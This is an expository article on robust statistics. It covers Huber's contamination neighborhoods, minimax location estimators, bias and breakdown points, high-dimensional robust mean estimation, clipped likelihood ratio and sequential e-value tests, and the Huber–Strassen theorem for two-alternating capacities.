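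A statistician who knows the distribution can deal with obvious errors. If every bad reading were absurdly far out, the statistician could discard them all, and the remaining 95% of the readings would give a variance of 1/0.95, or about 1.05. Bad readings do the most damage to the best possible analysis when they blend in with the good ones, as they do under F₀. They then flatten the sides of the normal curve, which removes information about its centre, and the best achievable variance is 1.26.

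According to *Short course on robust statistics* (2025), the same construction works for any smooth symmetric nominal density whose logarithm is concave, not only the normal. The least favorable density follows the nominal one until the nominal density's relative slope reaches k, then continues as an exponential. Huber's solution for small Kolmogorov balls also has exponential tails, although its centre has a different shape.

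### The premium for a guarantee

For ε = 0.05, the equation gives k ≈ 1.40. The worst-case variance simplifies to 1/[(1−ε)(1 − 2Φ(−k))], which is 1/(0.95 × 0.838), or about 1.26. If all the readings are good, the variance is about 1.05, compared with 1 for the mean, but the mean's worst-case variance is unbounded. Huber's estimator therefore needs about 5% more readings than the mean to be equally precise on good data, but its variance cannot exceed about 1.26 as long as the contamination is symmetric and no more than 5%. The extra readings resemble an insurance premium, and Huber later described robustness as cover "in the insurance sense" against small deviations that are difficult to detect.

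| ε | k | Huber's estimator, exact normality | Huber's estimator, worst case | Median, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.95 | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.60 |
| 0.05 | 1.40 | 1.05 | 1.26 | 1.74 |
| 0.10 | 1.14 | 1.08 | 1.49 | 1.94 |
| 0.20 | 0.86 | 1.14 | 2.05 | 2.45 |

The median is a poor choice by this criterion. Its variance under exact normality is 1.57, much higher than that of Huber's estimator, and its worst-case variance over the contamination neighborhood is also higher. Huber's estimator approaches the mean as ε approaches 0 and k grows without limit, and it approaches the median as ε approaches 1 and k shrinks to 0.

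A wrong guess of ε does little harm here. If a statistician assumes 5% contamination and uses k = 1.40, but the true level is 10%, the worst-case variance is 1.51, compared with 1.49 for the ideal k. Vallinayagam and colleagues constructed tests in which a slight error in ε was very harmful, but nothing similar happens in this problem. The spread of the good readings matters more, because k is a multiple of their standard deviation. Huber's 1964 theorem assumes that this standard deviation is known, but in practice the statistician must estimate it from the same data by a robust method.

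The worst-case variance also has a second interpretation. *Optimally Bounding the GES* splits it into

V(ψ, Φ)/(1−ε) + εγ²/(1−ε)²,

where V(ψ, Φ) is the variance under exact normality and γ is the gross-error sensitivity, the largest effect that a very small share of bad readings can have on the estimate, divided by that share. For Huber's estimator at ε = 0.05 the two terms are 1.10 and 0.15. Hampel's doctoral thesis had asked for the smallest variance under exact normality subject to a limit on γ, and the solutions are the same family of estimators. The 2015 notes conclude that Hampel's problem has a deep statistical meaning, while Huber's is "just a nice mathematical elaboration". Huber had the opposite complaint about Hampel's approach. It examines only infinitesimal contamination, and a limit on sensitivity at the nominal model does not guarantee stability in a neighborhood around it.

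### Bias that more data cannot remove

Gross errors are often one-sided, since a misplaced decimal point or a slipping instrument may produce readings that are mostly too high. Huber nevertheless assumed exact symmetry, though he called the assumption "repugnant" and contrary to the spirit of robustness. He did so because asymmetric contamination causes a bias that does not shrink as n grows, whereas random error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. In the limit, only the bias would matter and the median would always be optimal, even though random error usually matters more at practical sample sizes and contamination levels.

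Suppose that all the bad readings lie far to the right. The median then settles at the point b with half of all readings below it, where (1−ε)Φ(b) = ½. Its worst bias is therefore

b = Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1−ε))),

which is about 0.066 standard deviations for ε = 0.05 and 0.14 for ε = 0.1.

No estimator can do better, because two different centres can produce identical data. Consider the density

(1−ε) × the larger of φ(x − b) and φ(x + b).

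The density that equals the larger of (1−ε)φ(x − b) and (1−ε)φ(x + b) at each x has total probability (1−ε)·2Φ(b), which is 1 when Φ(b) = 1/(2(1−ε)). Because this density is nowhere below either curve, it belongs to the neighborhoods of both the normal distribution centred at b and the one centred at −b. Any single estimate must therefore miss one of these centres by at least b. For small ε this bound is about 1.25ε, and *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017) confirms that it applies to every algorithm, regardless of computing time.

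If the neighborhood is read as a state of belief, this limit means that at ε = 0.05 a learner with unlimited data may be unable to decide between two possible centres 0.13 standard deviations apart. Under exact normality, unlimited data would remove the uncertainty about θ.

For ε = 0.05, Huber's estimator has a worst bias of about 0.088, a third more than the median's. This is much smaller than the random error with 20 readings, about 0.25, but larger than the random error with 1,000 readings, about 0.035. Beyond roughly 140 readings, the median has a smaller worst-case mean squared error than Huber's estimator.

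Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar (2001) showed by simulation in *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location* that ignoring the bias can be very misleading. They drew 10,000 normal samples for each setting, placed the bad readings four standard deviations above the centre, and computed the usual 95% confidence interval around Huber's estimate with a k of 1.345. At 10% contamination, the interval contained the true centre in 91% of samples of 20 readings but in only 39% of samples of 200, because larger samples made the interval narrower around the wrong value. At 20% contamination and 200 readings, it almost never contained the true centre.

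Fraiman and colleagues then looked for the shortest intervals that remain valid under asymmetric contamination. The best estimators were almost indistinguishable from Huber's, but their k depends on the sample size. For 95% intervals at ε = 0.05, k falls from 1.16 with 20 readings to 0.55 with 500, which brings the estimator closer to the median. With 500 readings, the interval extends 0.157 on either side of the estimate, compared with 0.088 for the mean when the data are known to be exactly normal.

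In 1968 Huber had already removed the need for both symmetry and large samples. He fixed a tolerance a and minimized the larger of two probabilities, that the estimate is more than a too high and that it is more than a too low. In the solution, an observation's pull on the estimate again stops growing at k, which depends on ε and a but not on n. With this theory he also answered an objection he considered more serious than the one about symmetry, that a contamination level of 1% means something quite different for 10 readings, where there is probably no bad one, than for 1,000. He regretted that the finite-sample theory had received much less attention than the 1964 result.

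### The breakdown point

The breakdown point of an estimator is the largest share of the data that someone could replace with arbitrary values without being able to move the estimate arbitrarily far. It is zero for the mean, because changing one reading can move the mean any distance. It is just under a half for the median and, when the spread is known, for Huber's estimator. In the example with five readings, someone could replace any two without moving either of these estimates arbitrarily far, but not three.

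An estimator cannot have a breakdown point above a half if adding a constant to every reading adds the same constant to the estimate. If someone adds a million to half of the readings, nothing in the data shows which half is genuine. The median's worst bias, b, also becomes infinite at ε = ½. The worst-case variance under symmetric contamination does not reflect this limit, since it remains finite for every ε below 1.

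An estimator with a high breakdown point can still be inaccurate. At 40% contamination the median has not broken down, but its bias can be almost a full standard deviation. Huber also warned against maximizing the breakdown point for its own sake. His main example was the least median of squares, which fits a line or plane to data by minimizing the median squared error. In large samples it can withstand nearly 50% bad data, but its random error shrinks only in proportion to n^(−1/3), and its computing time grows exponentially with the number of coefficients. He advised that if a large sample contains that many bad readings, the statistician would do better to model them and find out what they are.

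### Many unknowns at once

Huber extended his theory to regression, in which the statistician estimates p coefficients that relate an outcome to p other variables. The original guarantee carries over when p is fixed and n is large. Donoho and Montanari (2015), in *Variance Breakdown of Huber (M)-estimators*, studied what happens when the two grow together, with m = n/p observations for each coefficient. If the statistician tunes k optimally, the worst-case variance per coefficient is

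1/(I(F₀) − 1/m),

and it is infinite if m·I(F₀) is 1 or less. At ε = 0.05 and two observations per coefficient, it is 3.38 instead of 1.26. At 15% contamination it is 13.9, and at about 19.2% it becomes infinite. Huber had mentioned a rule among crystallographers to have at least five observations per coefficient, and the formula supports it, since the worst-case variance at ε = 0.05 is then about 1.68.

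Donoho and Montanari checked the theory by simulating 500 observations and 250 coefficients, with bad errors of ±100. The standard error was 1.84 at 5% contamination and 37.9 at 18.75% contamination, which is just below the critical level.

Suppose we want to estimate the centre of a cloud of points in d dimensions, where the good points are normal with standard deviation 1 in every direction. Taking the median of each coordinate separately is fast, but one contaminant can bias all the coordinates at once. With ε = 0.05 and d = 100, an error of 0.066 in each coordinate puts the estimate 0.66 from the true centre. In general, the error grows like ε√d.

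This growth is avoidable in principle. The Tukey median is the point that maximizes the number of data points on the smaller side of the most lopsided cut through it. Its error is at most a constant times √(d/n) + ε, the best possible rate, and the part due to contamination, ε, does not grow with the dimension. But computing the Tukey median is infeasible when d is large. According to *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-dimensional Gaussians* (2016), every practical method known until shortly before then had an error of order ε√d. Two papers from 2016 improved on this, and one of them achieved an error of order ε√log(1/ε) in any number of dimensions.

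The successful methods use the fact that outliers that shift the mean noticeably in some direction also increase the variance in that direction. The algorithm looks for a direction with too much variance, deletes points far out along it, and repeats this until no such direction remains. The mean of the remaining points is then a good estimate. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2023), in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Gaussians with Huber Contamination*, refined the method by examining several directions together. Their algorithm removes the logarithmic factor from the error, which is then of order ε. It runs in time almost proportional to the size of the data and requires about d/ε² points, up to logarithmic factors.

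The rate ε depends on the good points being exactly or nearly normal. *Robust Sparse Estimation for Gaussians with Optimal Error under Huber Contamination* (2024) notes that if the statistician knows only that their tails are no heavier than normal ones, the best possible error is of order ε√log(1/ε), even in one dimension. So although a contamination neighborhood allows arbitrary bad data, its guarantees still depend on the shape of P. *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination* (2026) considers a milder kind of contamination that limits the bad data. The error can then become arbitrarily small, though there is strong evidence that achieving this takes either far more data than necessary or an impractical amount of computation.

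None of these difficulties requires the statistician to know ε, because fast algorithms reach the rate √(d/n) + ε without it. Stating how accurate the estimate is turns out to be much harder. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* assumes only that ε is at most 0.05 and proves that the smallest valid confidence set has a width of order

1/√log(n/d) + 1/√log(1/ε).

Even if the data are clean, halving this width requires raising n/d to its fourth power, say from 1,000 to a trillion. This is again because a contaminated sample from one centre can look like a clean sample from another. Computing the smallest set is also infeasible in high dimensions, and there is evidence that no fast algorithm can come close to it.

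### Contamination chosen after seeing the data

In Huber's model, H is fixed before the sample is drawn, but someone who tampers with a real data set can look at it first. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, proved that this advantage is limited. If an algorithm works on n observations against an adversary who must commit in advance, the statistician can collect a larger sample, pick n observations from it at random and run the same algorithm on them. The adversary does not know which observations will be picked, so seeing the sample helps little. The size of the larger sample need only be polynomial in n, although the proven bound grows like n⁴.

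Some increase in the number of observations is unavoidable. Blanc and Valiant cite the example of testing whether the mean of a high-dimensional normal distribution is zero. If n observations suffice against contamination chosen in advance, about n^(4/3) are needed against an adversary who sees the data. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that means 10,000 observations instead of 1,000.

An adversary's ability to delete good observations seems to matter more than its ability to see them. Diakonikolas and colleagues report evidence that fast algorithms cannot reduce the error below the order of ε√log(1/ε) when the adversary may replace observations instead of only adding them. The same limit applies to total variation neighborhoods, which also allow deletions, even though the adversary there must choose the corruption before seeing the data. It does not apply to Huber's contamination, which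 only adds observations.

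## Testing one hypothesis against another when both are only approximate

In his 1964 paper, Huber asked how to test hypotheses about the mean of contaminated normal data. A year later he answered the question for any two nominal models, P₀ and P₁. He replaced each hypothesis with a neighborhood of distributions near the nominal model, and the analyst has to decide which neighborhood the data come from. Deciding for P₁ when the data come from near P₀ is a false alarm, and the reverse error is a miss. As in estimation, the minimax procedure is the ordinary best procedure for a least favorable case, which here is a pair of distributions, one from each neighborhood.

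### How one observation can decide an ordinary test

The likelihood ratio of an observation x is p₁(x)/p₀(x), its probability or density under P₁ divided by that under P₀. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that if both models are exactly right, the best tests choose P₁ when this ratio exceeds a threshold. A test is best if no other test with the same or a smaller probability of a false alarm has a smaller probability of a miss.

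Suppose that a miss is λ times as bad as a false alarm. A test that decides for P₁ at outcome x adds p₀(x) to the expected loss, and one that decides for P₀ adds λp₁(x). The test with the smallest expected loss takes the smaller amount at every outcome, so it decides for P₁ exactly where p₁(x)/p₀(x) is greater than 1/λ. No other test can have fewer misses without more false alarms, because its expected loss would then be below the minimum. Varying λ gives a best test for every level of false alarms, provided that the analyst may decide at random when the ratio equals the threshold.

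With independent observations, the ratio for the whole data set is the product of the single ratios, so one bad reading can decide the test. Suppose that P₀ and P₁ are normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 0 and 1. A reading x then has the ratio e^(x−½). If a misplaced decimal point produces a reading of 100, that reading contributes a factor of e^99.5, which outweighs 198 readings of exactly 0. If P₀ gives some outcome a probability of zero, a single recording error can rule out P₀, however much other evidence supports it.

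Huber conjectured that a robust test should limit each observation's likelihood ratio p₁/p₀ before multiplying the ratios together, replacing any ratio below c′ with c′ and any ratio above c″ with c″. This is now known as the clipped likelihood ratio. Huber then proved that, with the right limits, the clipped test is exactly minimax.

### The least favorable pair

A test based on a single observation decides for P₁ when the outcome falls in a set R. Over the neighborhood of P₀, the largest probability of a false alarm is (1−ε)P₀(R) + ε, which occurs when the contaminant puts all its probability inside R. Likewise, the probability of a miss is largest when the contaminant of P₁ puts all its probability outside R.

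The set R depends on the threshold, but a useful least favorable pair (Q₀, Q₁) should be the worst case for every threshold at once. The contaminant of P₀ must therefore lie where the ratio q₁/q₀ is at its maximum. Adding probability to q₀ at an outcome lowers the ratio there, so the contaminant has to spread over the outcomes with the highest ratios until they all share the same ceiling, c″. The contaminant of P₁ lies elsewhere, so q₁ equals (1−ε)p₁ at these outcomes and q₀ must equal (1−ε)p₁/c″. At all other outcomes q₀ is (1−ε)p₀. With c₀ = (1−ε)/c″, both cases fit into one formula, and the same argument gives the other density:

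q₀ = max{(1−ε)p₀, c₀p₁},

q₁ = max{(1−ε)p₁, c₁p₀}.

The constants c₀ and c₁ follow from the requirement that each density has a total probability of 1. Dividing the second density by the first gives the clipped ratio

q₁/q₀ = max{c′, min{c″, p₁/p₀}}, where c′ = c₁/(1−ε).

For any threshold between c′ and c″, the probability of a false alarm under Q₀ equals the upper bound (1−ε)P₀(R) + ε, so no other distribution in the neighborhood gives a higher one. The same holds for misses under Q₁.

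Take three possible outcomes and ε = 0.1:

| Outcome | P₀ | P₁ | p₁/p₀ | Q₀ | Q₁ | q₁/q₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.540 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.351 | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 50 | 0.109 | 0.45 | 4.1 |

Multiplying P₀ by 0.9 gives 0.54, 0.351 and 0.009. The remaining 0.1 goes to outcome 3, which has the highest ratio. Multiplying P₁ by 0.9 gives 0.18, 0.27 and 0.45, and the remaining 0.1 goes to outcome 1.

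The ordinary ratio is as high as 50 only because P₀ gives outcome 3 a probability of 0.01. If P₀ gave outcome 3 a probability of 0.001 and moved the other 0.009 to outcome 2, the ordinary ratio would rise to 500, but the clipped ratio would rise only from 4.1 to 4.5. An analyst who cannot tell a probability of 1% from one of 0.1% therefore loses little by using the clipped test.

Suppose the analyst has 20 observations and gives both errors equal weight, which means a threshold of 1. The two tests then have these error probabilities:

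| | Ordinary test | Clipped test |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm, clean data | 0.02% | under 0.01% |
| Miss, clean data | 0.04% | 0.9% |
| False alarm, worst case | 20% | 2.5% |
| Miss, worst case | 0.3% | 3.8% |

Clipping raises the sum of the two errors on clean data from 0.06% to 0.9%, but lowers the worst-case sum from about 21% to 6.3%. No test based on 20 observations has a smaller worst-case sum.

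### Why the worst contaminant imitates the rival

In the example, the worst contaminant of each distribution always produces the outcome most typical under the other, which is outcome 3 for P₀'s contaminant and outcome 1 for P₁'s.

The two normal distributions with means 0 and 1 show the same pattern. At ε = 0.05, the clipped test treats readings above 1.45 as 1.45 and readings below −0.45 as −0.45. The worst contaminant of P₀ has about 86% of its probability between 1.45 and 3, where readings are ordinary under P₁, and less than 1% beyond 4.

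A contaminant that always produced a reading of 100 would harm the clipped test just as much, because every reading above 1.45 has the same clipped ratio. But it would not be least favorable, because an analyst who knew about it could discard those readings, as in estimation. In testing, contaminated readings do the most harm when they look like genuine readings from the other hypothesis.

Fauß and colleagues point out that testing has no intrinsic notion of an outlier, because an observation matters only through how strongly it favors one hypothesis over the other. A very large observation that is about equally likely under both hypotheses has a likelihood ratio near 1, which clipping leaves unchanged.

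Huber cautioned in 1965 that the few observations that disagree with the rest might be a prime source of information for improving the model. The clipped test limits the influence of such observations but does not use them to improve the model.

### Contamination that depends on the past

With n observations, the analyst multiplies the clipped ratios or, equivalently, adds their logarithms. Within Huber's neighborhoods, independent draws from Q₀ and Q₁ are the worst case, even if an opponent can adjust the contamination to the earlier observations.

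Suppose the opponent sees all earlier observations and then picks any distribution from the neighborhood of P₀ for the next one. Whatever the choice, the clipped ratio is no more likely to exceed any given level than it would be under Q₀. We can therefore generate the opponent's observation and a draw from Q₀ with the same random number, so that the draw from Q₀ always has at least as high a ratio. After n steps, the total for the independent draws from Q₀ is at least as high as the opponent's total, so a false alarm is at least as likely under Q₀. The same argument with Q₁ bounds the probability of a miss.

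Knowing the past does not help the opponent, because Q₀ is the most harmful choice whatever the total so far. Fauß and colleagues stress that independence is a result here, not an assumption. Fauß and Zoubir (2015), in *Old Bands, New Tracks*, note that the same test is minimax when the observations are independent but each has its own distribution from the set.

The argument does not cover an adversary who alters the data after seeing all of them. Clipping still limits the damage, because changing one observation moves the sum of the logarithms by at most log c″ − log c′, which is 2.07 in the three-outcome example. Vallinayagam and colleagues used this limit to prove that such an adversary is only slightly worse than an ordinary contaminant.

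All this assumes the per-observation reading of ε. On the whole-model reading, the entire data set is a single draw, so the theorem clips the product, not the separate factors. As n grows, clean data from P₀ and P₁ become almost perfectly distinguishable, and the two clipping limits approach ε/(1−ε) and (1−ε)/ε. With ε = 0.1 these are 1/9 and 9, so the ratio between the least favorable distributions never exceeds 9, however large n is. The worst-case probability of each error stays at ε or more for any test that can reach both decisions. With a threshold of 1, clipping the product never changes the decision, so the ordinary test is already minimax. This agrees with the earlier rule that contamination does not change the ranking of acts with the same worst payoff.

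### When the two sets meet

A distribution Q belongs to both neighborhoods if its density is at least (1−ε)p₀ and at least (1−ε)p₁ everywhere. The larger of p₀ and p₁ at each outcome adds up to 1 + d, where d is the total variation distance between P₀ and P₁. A common member therefore exists exactly when (1−ε)(1+d) ≤ 1, or

ε ≥ d/(1+d).

In the three-outcome example, d is 0.49, so the sets meet at ε ≈ 0.33. The distribution (0.40, 0.26, 0.34) then belongs to both. If it generates the data, both hypotheses are true, and no amount of data can show which nominal model was contaminated. Both clipping limits equal 1, so every data set has a clipped likelihood ratio of 1.

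Tests deteriorate well before this point. Vallinayagam and colleagues use the fact that the number of observations needed for a fixed reliability is, up to a constant factor, the reciprocal of the squared Hellinger distance between Q₀ and Q₁. This distance is the sum of (√q₀ − √q₁)² over the outcomes. For the example it gives:

| ε | Lower limit c′ | Upper limit c″ | Observations needed, relative to clean data |
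|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 4.1 | about 3 |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 1.9 | about 11 |
| 0.3 | 0.94 | 1.14 | about 230 |
| 0.33 | 1 | 1 | no number is enough |

Fauß and colleagues compare the meeting point to the breakdown point of an estimator. Unlike the breakdown point, which varies with the estimator, the meeting point depends only on the two nominal models, so a better test cannot raise it. For normal distributions with means −2 and 0 and standard deviations 2 and 4, they put the meeting point at about 28%.

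The unavoidable bias in estimating a location is the same phenomenon, because the neighborhoods of two normal distributions meet when the distance between their centres is twice the median's worst-case bias.

Huber also solved the problem for total variation balls. In the example with a radius of 0.1, the limits are 0.60 and 3.6, slightly tighter than for contamination, and the balls meet when the radius reaches d/2, or 0.245. Vallinayagam and colleagues found the least favorable pair for trimming, where the sets meet only at ε = d, or 0.49. Trimming only deletes observations, so an outcome that is impossible under P₀ still proves P₀ false. For density bands, each least favorable density depends on the other, so Fauß and colleagues compute them alternately until they converge. Huber and Strassen showed which other sets have such a pair, but the approach does not generally extend to three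 or more hypotheses.

### How many observations a robust test needs

If ε is at most d/4, the required number of observations is between order 1/d and order 1/d². Vallinayagam and colleagues proved that contamination changes this number by at most a constant factor if ε is at most a ninth of the squared Hellinger distance between P₀ and P₁.

The number of observations a test needs can rise abruptly as the contamination fraction ε increases. In one example with three outcomes and a small number η, one hypothesis gives the outcomes probabilities ½ − 10η, ½ + 8η and 2η, and the other gives them ½, ½ and 0. Without contamination, the third outcome is rare but conclusive, because only the first hypothesis allows it, and the test needs about 1/η observations, up to a constant factor. When ε reaches about 2η, contamination can make the third outcome equally common under both hypotheses. The test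 then has to rely on the slight differences in the probabilities of the other two outcomes, and it needs about 1/η² observations.

If η is one in a million, lowering ε from 2 in a million to 1.8 in a million reduces the required number of observations by a factor of about 80, because the third outcome becomes informative again. A slight underestimate of ε can make a test fail for the same reason, since a test designed for the lower level still treats the third outcome as evidence for the first hypothesis. Vallinayagam and colleagues conclude that no simple formula based on a distance between P₀ and P₁ is likely to give the required number of observations.

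### Tests that can stop at any time

In a sequential test the analyst decides after each observation whether to continue. Abraham Wald's classical version stops when the product of the likelihood ratios falls below one limit or rises above another. In his 1965 paper, Huber clipped the ratios in this test as well, and the same pair (Q₀, Q₁) maximizes both error probabilities.

The distribution that causes the most errors need not be the one that makes the test take longest. In 1985 Quang showed, in *Robust Sequential Testing*, that Huber's pair is also the worst for the expected number of observations in the limit where the two nominal models approach each other and their neighborhoods shrink at an appropriate rate.

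Huber did not explain how to choose the limits for a given probability of a false alarm. Saha and Ramdas (2024), in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives*, solved this problem with e-values. An e-value is the observed value of a nonnegative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 under every distribution in the first hypothesis. It resembles the payoff from a stake of 1 in a game that is fair or unfavorable if that hypothesis is true. If a gambler starts with 1 and reinvests everything after each observation, the gambler's wealth is the product of the payoffs. By an inequality that Jean Ville proved in 1939, the probability that this wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α if the first hypothesis is true. The analyst can therefore check after every observation and reject the first hypothesis when the wealth reaches 20, and the probability of a false alarm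 will be at most 5%.

For a contamination neighborhood, the clipped ratio is itself an e-value. Its expected value is exactly 1 under Q₀ and no higher under any other member of the set. Saha and Ramdas wanted a guarantee for the larger total variation ball, so they divide the clipped ratio by

E_P₀[q₁/q₀] + ε(c″ − c′).

The second term is the most that the expected value of a quantity between c′ and c″ can rise when the distribution changes by ε in total variation. In the three-outcome example, the divisor is only 1.013. The guarantee holds even when the contamination depends on the past, because the bound applies to each observation given the earlier ones.

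What matters for speed is the average growth of the logarithm of the wealth per observation under the second hypothesis. On clean data with known models, the best possible growth rate is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of P₁ from P₀, which is 1.66 in the example. Saha and Ramdas proved that their rate approaches this value as ε goes to zero. For fixed ε, they proved that the worst-case rate is at least

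D(Q₁, Q₀) − 2ε(log c″ − log c′) − log(1 + 2ε(c″ − c′)),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. At ε = 0.1 this bound is negative in the example and so guarantees nothing. The test itself does much better. Its worst-case rate over the total variation ball is 0.278, and the best achievable rate is 0.284. At 0.278, reaching a wealth of 20 takes about 11 observations.

Saha and Ramdas also extended the method to hypotheses that contain many nominal models. If the first hypothesis has many, the method uses the one closest to P₁ in Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the second has many, the analyst estimates P₁ robustly from earlier observations and updates the estimate at each step. The limit on false alarms needs no assumptions about the nominal models, but the results on growth do.

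### Doing better when the actual distribution is milder

Huber's test uses the same clipped ratio throughout. Fauß and colleagues write that a minimax test tolerates uncertainty about the distribution instead of reducing it. If the actual distribution is easier to recognize than Q₁, the test does not take advantage of that.

Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs*, developed a sequential test whose first hypothesis is a total variation ball of radius ε around a known distribution P with k possible outcomes. The second hypothesis is every distribution outside the ball, so the analyst does not have to specify P₁.

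Before each observation, the method estimates the actual distribution from the counts so far, adding 1 to each outcome's count. It then bets as if the estimate were correct. The best such bet is again a clipped ratio, now of the estimate to P, with limits that keep the bet's expected value at or below 1 for every distribution in the ball. A poor estimate therefore slows the test down but does not increase the risk of a false alarm.

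Let Γ(S) be the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence of the actual distribution S from any member of the ball. An analyst who knew S could make the logarithm of the wealth grow by Γ(S) per observation on average, and no valid test can do better. The adaptive test falls short of this benchmark by an expected total of at most

log C(n+k−1, k−1)

after n observations, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The shortfall grows only logarithmically with n. As α goes to zero, the expected number of observations before rejection approaches log(1/α)/Γ(S), the smallest possible value. These results assume independent observations from a distribution that gives every outcome a positive probability.

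Saha and Ramdas tested the method on a simulated problem with four outcomes. Each had a probability of 0.25 under P, and ε was 0.05. They designed the fixed clipped test against a ball of the same radius around (0.37, 0.13, 0.25, 0.25), and drew the data from (0.37, 0.08, 0.30, 0.25), which lies on the edge of that ball but is much easier to detect than its least favorable member. With α = 0.05, the average number of observations before rejection over 10,000 runs was:

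| Test | Average number of observations |
|---|---|
| Fixed clipped test | 195.3 |
| Adaptive test | 98.1 |
| Test that knows the actual distribution | 52.7 |

This case favors the adaptive test, because knowing the actual distribution raises the growth rate from 0.015 to 0.059 per observation. If the data came from the least favorable member, (0.32, 0.18, 0.25, 0.25), the fixed test would already have the best possible rate, about 0.0017, so the adaptive test could not improve on it and would still need observations to learn the distribution.

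Distributions just outside the ball need a different strategy, so Saha and Ramdas built a second betting process for them. After 1, 2, 4, 8, ... observations, it finds the event whose observed frequency most exceeds its nominal probability, and bets on that event during the next block if the excess is greater than ε. For fixed α, the expected number of observations is at most of order log log(1/Γ(S))/Γ(S) as S approaches the ball, and no test can achieve a uniformly smaller order. Splitting the initial stake equally between the two processes preserves both guarantees and reduces the logarithm of the wealth by at most log 2.

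## Capacities and the Huber–Strassen theorem

In 1965 Huber derived separate formulas for the least favorable pairs under contamination and total variation. Huber and Strassen (1973), in *Minimax Tests and the Neyman-Pearson Lemma for Capacities*, identified a general property of sets of distributions that guarantees such a pair. Strassen had approached the problem differently. According to Augustin (1999), in *Neyman-Pearson Testing under Interval Probability by Globally Least Favorable Pairs*, he proved a version for finitely many outcomes in 1964 and noticed a year later that a weaker condition on the set's upper probabilities was enough.

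### Two-alternating capacities

A capacity v gives every event a number between 0 and 1. The impossible event gets 0, the certain event gets 1, and v(A) is at most v(B) whenever A is contained in B. Unlike a probability distribution, a capacity need not be additive. Gustave Choquet developed the theory in *Theory of Capacities*, starting from the capacity of a body to hold electric charge. The upper probability of any set of distributions is a capacity. Conversely, a capacity v determines the set of all distributions Q with Q(A) ≤ v(A) for every event A.

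A capacity is two-alternating if

v(A∪B) + v(A∩B) ≤ v(A) + v(B)

for all events A and B. For a probability distribution the two sides are equal.

The contamination neighborhood has the upper probability v(A) = (1−ε)P(A) + ε for every nonempty event A, and v(∅) = 0. It satisfies the 2-alternating inequality v(A ∪ B) + v(A ∩ B) ≤ v(A) + v(B). If A and B overlap, the two sides are equal, because each contains ε twice and the terms with P are equal by additivity. If A and B are nonempty and do not overlap, the left side contains ε only once, so it is smaller by ε.

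For the total variation ball, the upper probability is P(A) + ε, capped at 1. Buja (1986), in *On the Huber-Strassen Theorem*, gives a short argument that covers both this ball and the contamination neighborhood. A special capacity has the form v(A) = f(P(A)) for every possible event A, where f is a concave function with f(1) = 1. P(A∩B) and P(A∪B) have the same sum as P(A) and P(B) but are at least as far apart. When two points move apart with their sum fixed, the total of a concave function at those points does not increase, so v(A∩B) + v(A∪B) ≤ v(A) + v(B). Contamination corresponds to f(x) = (1−ε)x + ε, and total variation to f(x) = x + ε, capped at 1. Bednarski (1981), in *On Solutions of Minimax Test Problems for Special Capacities*, showed that f must be concave if the inequality is to hold for every nominal model.

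### Two coins with unknown dependence

Some simple sets violate the inequality. Suppose two coins are fair, but nobody knows how their results depend on each other. The results might always match, always differ, or fall anywhere in between. If p is the probability of two heads, the probability of two tails is also p, and each of the two mixed results has probability ½ − p. The two-coin set contains the distribution for each p from 0 to ½.

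Let A be the event that the first coin lands heads and B the event that the second does. Both have an upper probability of ½. The probability of at least one head is 1 − p, so its upper probability is 1. The upper probability of two heads is ½. The left side of the inequality is therefore 1.5 and the right side is 1.

Different members of the set attain the two upper probabilities on the left. At least one head is certain only if p = 0, and the probability of two heads is ½ only if p = ½. If v is two-alternating and there are finitely many outcomes, this cannot happen with nested events, where each event contains the next. A single member of the set that v bounds then gives all the nested events their upper probabilities.

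The converse is also true and easy to prove. Suppose that some member Q gives both A∩B and A∪B their upper probabilities. Then

v(A∪B) + v(A∩B) = Q(A∪B) + Q(A∩B) = Q(A) + Q(B) ≤ v(A) + v(B).

This matters for testing because raising a test's threshold shrinks its rejection region, so the rejection regions for different thresholds are nested. A distribution that is least favorable at every threshold must give each of these regions its upper probability.

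### The Choquet integral

The same fact about nested events links capacities to expected values. If a payoff f is never negative, its expected value under a distribution Q is the area under the curve Q(f > t) as t runs from 0 upwards. Replacing Q with v gives the Choquet integral:

∫₀^∞ v(f > t) dt.

If f can be negative but has a lower bound, one adds a constant to make it nonnegative and subtracts the constant from the result.

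If v is two-alternating and there are finitely many outcomes, the Choquet integral of f is the upper expectation of f over the set of probabilities that v bounds. No member Q of the set can give f a higher expected value, because Q(f > t) never exceeds v(f > t). Some member attains the integral because the events f > t are nested, and two-alternation then guarantees a member that gives all of them their upper probabilities at once. For the contamination neighborhood, the upper expectation is (1−ε)E_P[f] + ε·sup f.

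For the two-coin set, the Choquet integral is too high. If f is the number of heads, every member gives it an expected value of exactly 1, since both coins are fair. The Choquet integral adds the upper probability of at least one head to that of two heads, which gives 1.5. An agent that used it here would treat the expected number of heads as uncertain, even though it knows that value exactly.

### The theorem

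Let v₀ and v₁ be two-alternating capacities, and let each hypothesis consist of all the distributions that its capacity bounds. The outcomes may form any Polish space, a broad class that includes finite sets and the real line, and on infinite spaces the capacities must also satisfy a continuity condition. If the two sets have no common member, Huber and Strassen proved that they contain a pair (Q₀, Q₁) whose likelihood ratio π = q₁/q₀ satisfies

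Q₀(π > t) = v₀(π > t) and Q₁(π ≤ t) = v₁(π ≤ t)

for every t. A test that decides for the second hypothesis when π exceeds t therefore has its highest probability of a false alarm under Q₀ and its highest probability of a miss under Q₁, whatever the threshold. For n independent observations, the analyst multiplies the ratios, and independent draws from Q₀ and Q₁ are again the worst case. One pair thus solves the problem for every threshold and every sample size.

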